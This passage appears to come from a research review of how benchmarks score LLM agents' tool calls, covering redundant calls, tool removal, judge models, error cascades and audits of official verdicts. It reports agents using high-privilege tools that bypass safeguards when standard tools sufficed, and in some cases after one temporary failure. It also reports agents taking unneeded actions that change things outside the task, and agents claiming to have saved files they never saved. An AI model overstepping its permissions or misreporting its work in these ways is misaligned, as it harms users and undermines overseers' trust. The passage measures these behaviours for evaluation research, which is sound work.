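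A fall in calls is therefore hard to interpret without the missed-call rates from before and after the change. For a trained model, the evaluator also has to repeat the no-tool run, because training can change what the model can do without tools. With tools disabled, a model trained with *AdaTIR* beat its GRPO baseline by 4.8 points on the 2024 AIME. If the evaluator kept the labels from the original no-tool run, some of the model's new correct answers would count as missed calls. But if only the new labels were used, a model that had become better at mathematics could seem to have become better at deciding when to call. Reporting results under both sets of labels would distinguish the two improvements.

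## How are calls judged in long tasks, and can the judgments be trusted?

For a single question, an evaluator can compare the model's answers with and without a tool. Long tasks are harder to evaluate because an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, makes many calls. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analyses runs that average 28 steps on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and 33 on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, with some runs reaching 200. An agent would fail nearly all of these tasks without tools, so the same comparison would show that it needed tools but not which calls it needed.

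A long run isn't in itself evidence of waste, because hard tasks take more calls. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a DeepSeek agent succeeded on 279 of the 287 search tasks it finished within 20 actions, but on only 24 of the 170 that took 61 to 100 actions.

### The value of a call depends on the other calls

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that has to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. Its first search returns a passage that names Linda Lingle but doesn't mention her party, so the passage can't answer the question by itself. The agent then uses her name in its next search, which finds the party.

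To see how common this is, they ran Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 questions with up to four searches each. They deleted one retrieved document at a time, let the agent continue from that point, and compared the final answer, the next search and the number of turns with the original run. For 35.7% of the 23,322 documents, the deletion made the run worse overall even though the document alone didn't help a separate reader answer the question.

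That figure probably overstates how often documents matter in this way. Single documents helped the reader in only 3.3% of cases, so almost any document whose deletion hurt the run would qualify. Deletions also helped about as much as they hurt, with an average effect of almost exactly zero on the combined measure and very slightly better final answers. Any change to what an agent reads can change what it does next, for better or worse. Shuffling the documents without deleting any would show how much of the effect is chance.

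Deleting one thing at a time also gives misleading results when calls overlap. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on limiting agents' permissions, defines the necessity of a tool $t$ relative to the other available tools $S$:

$$N(t \mid S) = P(\text{success} \mid S \text{ and } t) - P(\text{success} \mid S)$$

Suppose an agent needs a phone number that it could find in either the contacts or the email archive, and that it succeeds 95% of the time if it can use at least one of them. Removing either one changes nothing, so each has a necessity of zero, even though the agent needs at least one of them. If the task instead requires both tools, removing either one lowers success from 95% to 0%, so each gets credit for all 95 points. Testing every combination would avoid these problems, but 33 calls have more than eight billion combinations.

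### Four ways to score one run

Suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's meeting with Dana to Friday. The agent makes five calls:

1. It searches the contacts for "Dana" and finds two people.
2. It opens Dana Reed's calendar, which doesn't contain the meeting.
3. It opens Dana Cole's calendar, which does.
4. It moves the meeting to Friday.
5. It emails the whole sales team about the change.

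| Method | What the evaluator does | Result for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | Checks that the meeting is on Friday | Pass, unless the check also covers sent emails |
| Reference sequence | Compares the calls with a list written in advance | Fail if the list omits call 2, even without the email |
| Tool removal | Takes away the email tool and reruns the task | The meeting still moves, so the email tool was unnecessary. Call 2 can't be tested this way, because call 3 needs the same tool |
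| Judge model | Has another model read the log and label each call | Probably catches the email, but may label call 2 as wasted |

Call 2 looks wasteful only afterwards. The agent had two Danas to choose from and no way to tell which one the user meant.

### Valid routes and shortest routes

Scoring against a reference sequence is fairer if it accepts every valid order of calls. Yu, Liu and colleagues do this in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026). For their benchmark, WildToolBench, experts mark which calls depend on which, and a program lists every order that respects those dependencies. The benchmark has 256 dialogues modelled on real user behaviour, each with four tasks. A quarter of all the tasks need one call, a quarter need several, a quarter are casual talk or questions that need no tool, and a quarter lack information that the model should ask for.

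The paper reports "redundant call" errors as a share of each model's errors. The last column of this table converts them to a share of all tasks.

| Model | No tool needed | Should ask | One call | Several calls | All four tasks right | "Redundant call" errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 94.9% | 52.3% | 56.6% | 40.2% | 14.5% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.5% | 41.8% | 60.2% | 43.8% | 12.5% | 7.1% |
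| Grok 4 | 66.0% | 33.6% | 59.4% | 41.4% | 10.2% | 8.9% |
| xLAM-2-70B | 64.8% | 28.9% | 64.5% | 36.7% | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 31.6% | 46.1% | 34.4% | 5.9% | 16.1% |

None of the 57 models got all four tasks right in more than 15% of the dialogues. A model can score this low even if it gets most individual tasks right. Gemini was right on 61% of them, and at that rate it would get four in a row right 14% of the time. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, argue that benchmarks should compare success on long tasks with a prediction from short ones, so that the ordinary compounding of errors isn't mistaken for a special weakness in long tasks. WildToolBench allows only a rough version of that comparison, because its individual tasks are part of a dialogue. They do seem to get harder as the dialogue goes on, with Gemini's accuracy falling from 78% on the first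 task to 50% on the fourth.

Accuracy also fell when dialogues switched more often between kinds of task. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a model that has just called a tool tends to call one again.

The "redundant call" figures miss some unneeded calls. xLAM failed 90 of the 256 tasks that needed no tool, presumably by calling one, yet it has only 23 redundant-call errors in the whole benchmark. The other failures must be counted under different labels, such as a wrong tool name. The scoring can also penalise harmless calls, because any call outside the listed routes ends the match.

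*DetourBench* (2026) compares the number of calls a model makes with the minimum needed to complete the task. Its tasks use networks of records small enough for a program to search completely and prove that minimum, $L_o$. A successful run with $C$ calls scores $L_o/C$. Five models attempted 25 tasks three times each. Success rates ranged from 59% for GLM-5.2 to 96% for Claude Opus 5, and the average score of successful runs ranged from 0.80 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 0.89 for Claude.

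On eight tasks, all five models succeeded every time but made different numbers of calls. On one task that required at least 15 calls, Claude averaged 17.0 and GLM 21.7. GLM made no repeated or invalid calls on that task. Its extra calls opened records unrelated to the answer, so a count of duplicates would have missed them.

The shortest route is a harsh standard, though, because the program that finds it has access to the location of everything. An agent may have to open several similar records to find the right one, and *DetourBench* doesn't distinguish this reasonable exploration from waste. It also kept tasks partly because the models performed differently on them, so the gaps between models are probably larger than on typical tasks.

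In another of its experiments, apparent waste depended heavily on what the agent knew at the start. Four models attempted 40 problems with and without one sentence that pointed to the right view of the data. Without the sentence, they read 2.9 more irrelevant provisions per run, and their success rate fell from 81% to 40%.

### When one error spoils the rest

Wrong calls can also lead to more wrong calls. In the routing tasks from the section on use errors, Noorain and colleagues scored each step twice, once after a correct history and once after the model's own history, including any mistakes.

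In tasks with six linked steps, Llama-3.1-8B got 57% of steps right when given a correct history of earlier steps and 18% when given its own. ALLaM-2-7B got 48% and 15%. Each model lost almost 70% of its accuracy to its own earlier mistakes. Of the larger models, Llama-3.3-70B lost 19% of its accuracy, and Qwen3.6-27B made no mistakes in 298 steps.

The scoring rule accounts for much of the loss. Each tool computed its result with a hidden formula, so after one wrong call a model couldn't return to the reference values. All 869 steps that followed a mistake counted as wrong, however sensible they were. A model with a 57% chance of getting each step right until its first error, and no way to recover afterward, would average about 21% correct over six steps, close to Llama's 18%.

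Noorain and colleagues then rescored the saved outputs and gave credit for any call that continued correctly from the value the model actually had. Under this rule, an earlier mistake lowered accuracy on later steps by 15% for Llama and 32% for ALLaM, compared with 100% for both under the original rule. The estimates are imprecise and come from artificial tasks, but they suggest that scoring against a fixed reference counts one mistake many times. Such scoring would also count an agent's calls to recover from a mistake as errors.

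### Taking a tool away

In *Eta Given Delta*, a company paper from Foam, research engineer Iskandar tested tool removal on real software tasks. She used the 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE in which an agent must find and fix a bug. The agent can read and edit code. It can also read, but not change, system logs, developers' discussions, and tickets that describe issues and features. She ran two models with all three of these read-only sources, with only the logs, and with none.

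GPT-5.4 also judged whether each call to these sources had made a correct fix more likely, after reading the run up to just before the call and up to just after it.

| | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with all three sources | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Solved with logs only | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Solved with none of the three | 6 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Useful log calls, all three sources | 52 of 79 | 26 of 47 |
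| Useful log calls, logs only | 58 of 87 | 23 of 43 |
| Useful discussion calls | 7 of 49 | 3 of 23 |
| Useful ticket calls | 23 of 76 | 3 of 34 |

Removing the discussions and tickets more than halved the calls to these sources, from 204 to 87 for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 104 to 43 for Gemini, without lowering accuracy. The evidence that the logs helped is weaker, because it rests on three or four tasks per model. Even if no task had changed in the opposite direction, chance alone would produce a four-task difference about one time in eight. Iskandar ran each set twice and reports consistent accuracy, which is somewhat reassuring.

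She also reports that "tool efficiency", the average share of useful calls in a run, rose from 0.36 to 0.72 for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.59 for Gemini. Efficiency rose because the mostly useless calls to the other two sources were gone, not because the agents got better at using the logs. The share of useful log calls barely changed, going from 66% to 67% for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 55% to 53% for Gemini.

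Iskandar counts a tool as useful if more than half of its calls are useful. By that rule, a log-search tool that fails four times and then finds the crucial error is not useful. Testing a tool by removing it would avoid that mistake, but this doesn't work for every tool. She didn't remove the code-editing tool, since no agent could fix a bug without it.

Judges tend to find more waste when they can see how a run ended. For *CARE-PO*, a judge reviewed 221 completed runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. It found that 68% of calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. This rule counts dead ends as removable, even if the agent had good reason to explore them.

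### Calls that act on the world

An unneeded search mostly wastes time, but an unneeded call that deletes a file or sends a message can do damage even if the final answer is right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run with 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. A count of calls would give each of these actions the same weight as any of the other 96.

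An agent can also take an unnecessary risk by using a more powerful tool than the task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench to measure this. Each of its 544 scenarios has three standard tools and three high-privilege ones, which have broader access or bypass safeguards. Any of the six can complete the task, so checking only the result would not reveal that an agent had used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal HR system or write directly to the database.

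The tools are simulated. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, and the second works. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a high-privilege tool within five turns, before trying all the standard ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Failures made it more likely. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in 5 scenarios, switched to one after trying a single standard tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35.

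The measure does not count high-privilege calls made after each standard tool has failed once, even though a retry would have worked. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark in October 2026 and counted those calls too. The first column below is from the original study and the other three are from the rerun.

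| Model | High-privilege tool used early, original | Used early, rerun | Used at any point | Completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
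| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |

Kimi looks fairly careful by the main measure, but it used a high-privilege tool in 87% of scenarios. Claude rarely used one, but it completed only 20% of the tasks by any means. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. Many users would prefer that to a direct write to the database, although one retry would have worked. Llama's rate fell from 55.9% to 12.9% between the two studies, so differences in set-up can greatly affect the results.

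These rates also describe how agents react to failures rather than how they normally choose tools. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in only 8.1% of scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues didn't run that test on the larger models.

The researchers also tried adding a privilege label to each tool's description. For Qwen3.5-397B, this halved early use of high-privilege tools, but use at any point fell only from 77% to 73%. The labels mostly made the model try the standard tools first. When they also told the model to prefer the least powerful tool and retry after failures, the share of tasks it completed without a high-privilege tool rose from 19% to 51%.

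### How often are the official verdicts wrong?

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts read the logs of 496 runs and compared the experts' verdicts with the official ones. The expert and official verdicts differed on 92 runs (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Official scoring | Runs | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (retail) | Final database and checks on the reply | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
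| MCP-Atlas | Judge model checks the claims in the answer | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Form of the calls and final simulator state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge model | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

Some of these errors cancel out in the overall score. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, the official scoring wrongly failed eight runs and wrongly passed three. Its total was five runs too low, or about 4 points, even though nearly 10% of the verdicts were wrong.

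The table below gives an example of each main type of error and its likely effect on a count of unnecessary calls. The examples for fixed routes, imagined completion and answer-only scoring are made up, and the others come from the audit.

| Error type | Example | Effect on a count of unnecessary calls |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict state matching | BFCL fails a run over punctuation or a field irrelevant to the task | A harmless extra call can cause a failure |
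| Fixed route | The agent finds an order by email address, but the reference uses the order number | Valid extra calls count as errors |
| Wrong answer key | The agent correctly gives the cost of the remaining flights as $708, but the key requires "1628", which includes cancelled ones | None directly, but a wrong key can mislabel whether the model needed a tool |
| Wrong basis for credit | A user asks to return two orders, and the agent passes the user to a human. It passes because the database hasn't changed, as expected | Hides missed calls, and unneeded calls that leave the database unchanged |
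| Changing criteria | LiveMCPBench's judge writes new criteria for a task each time it scores it | If the judge labels calls, the same call can get different labels |
| Imagined completion | The judge accepts a claim that the agent saved a file, but the log has no such call | Hides missed calls |
| Answer-only scoring | A correct report passes after forty pointless searches | Unnecessary calls are invisible |

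Fixed routes and answer-only scoring are the biggest problems for measuring unnecessary calls. Scoring against a fixed route counts too many calls as unnecessary, while a judge that reads only the final answer can't count any. BFCL's separate irrelevance test avoids both problems because any call there is an error.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The standard deviation is more informative than the range, which tends to grow with the number of runs. With a standard deviation of this size, two runs would differ by about 6 points on average, enough to reorder models with similar scores.

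Not all of this variation comes from the judge. In each run, the agent started over, and the judge model (GPT-4.1-mini) wrote new criteria and then scored the new log against them. Scoring the same logs repeatedly would show how much comes from the judge.

Another limitation of the audit is that it tested only one agent per benchmark, Kimi K2.6 on τ²-Bench and MiniMax M2.7 on the other three. Other agents would probably trigger different scoring errors. Experts reviewed "flagged" runs, but the paper doesn't make clear how it chose them. If it favoured suspicious runs, 18.5% is too high an estimate for these benchmarks as a whole. This is less of a concern for LiveMCPBench, where the experts reviewed all 95 tasks. The audit also mistakenly lists the flight example under retail.

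The researchers also have an interest in the result, because they offer their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. It checks the final state with a program and uses a judge model only for qualities such as clear communication. In 420 runs, covering six models on 70 tasks, its verdicts matched the experts' 401 times (95.5%). But the experts passed 365 of those runs, so a benchmark that passed every run would have agreed with them 87% of the time. The tasks and most of the models also differ from those in the audit, so the 95.5% isn't directly comparable with the agreement rates of the other four benchmarks.
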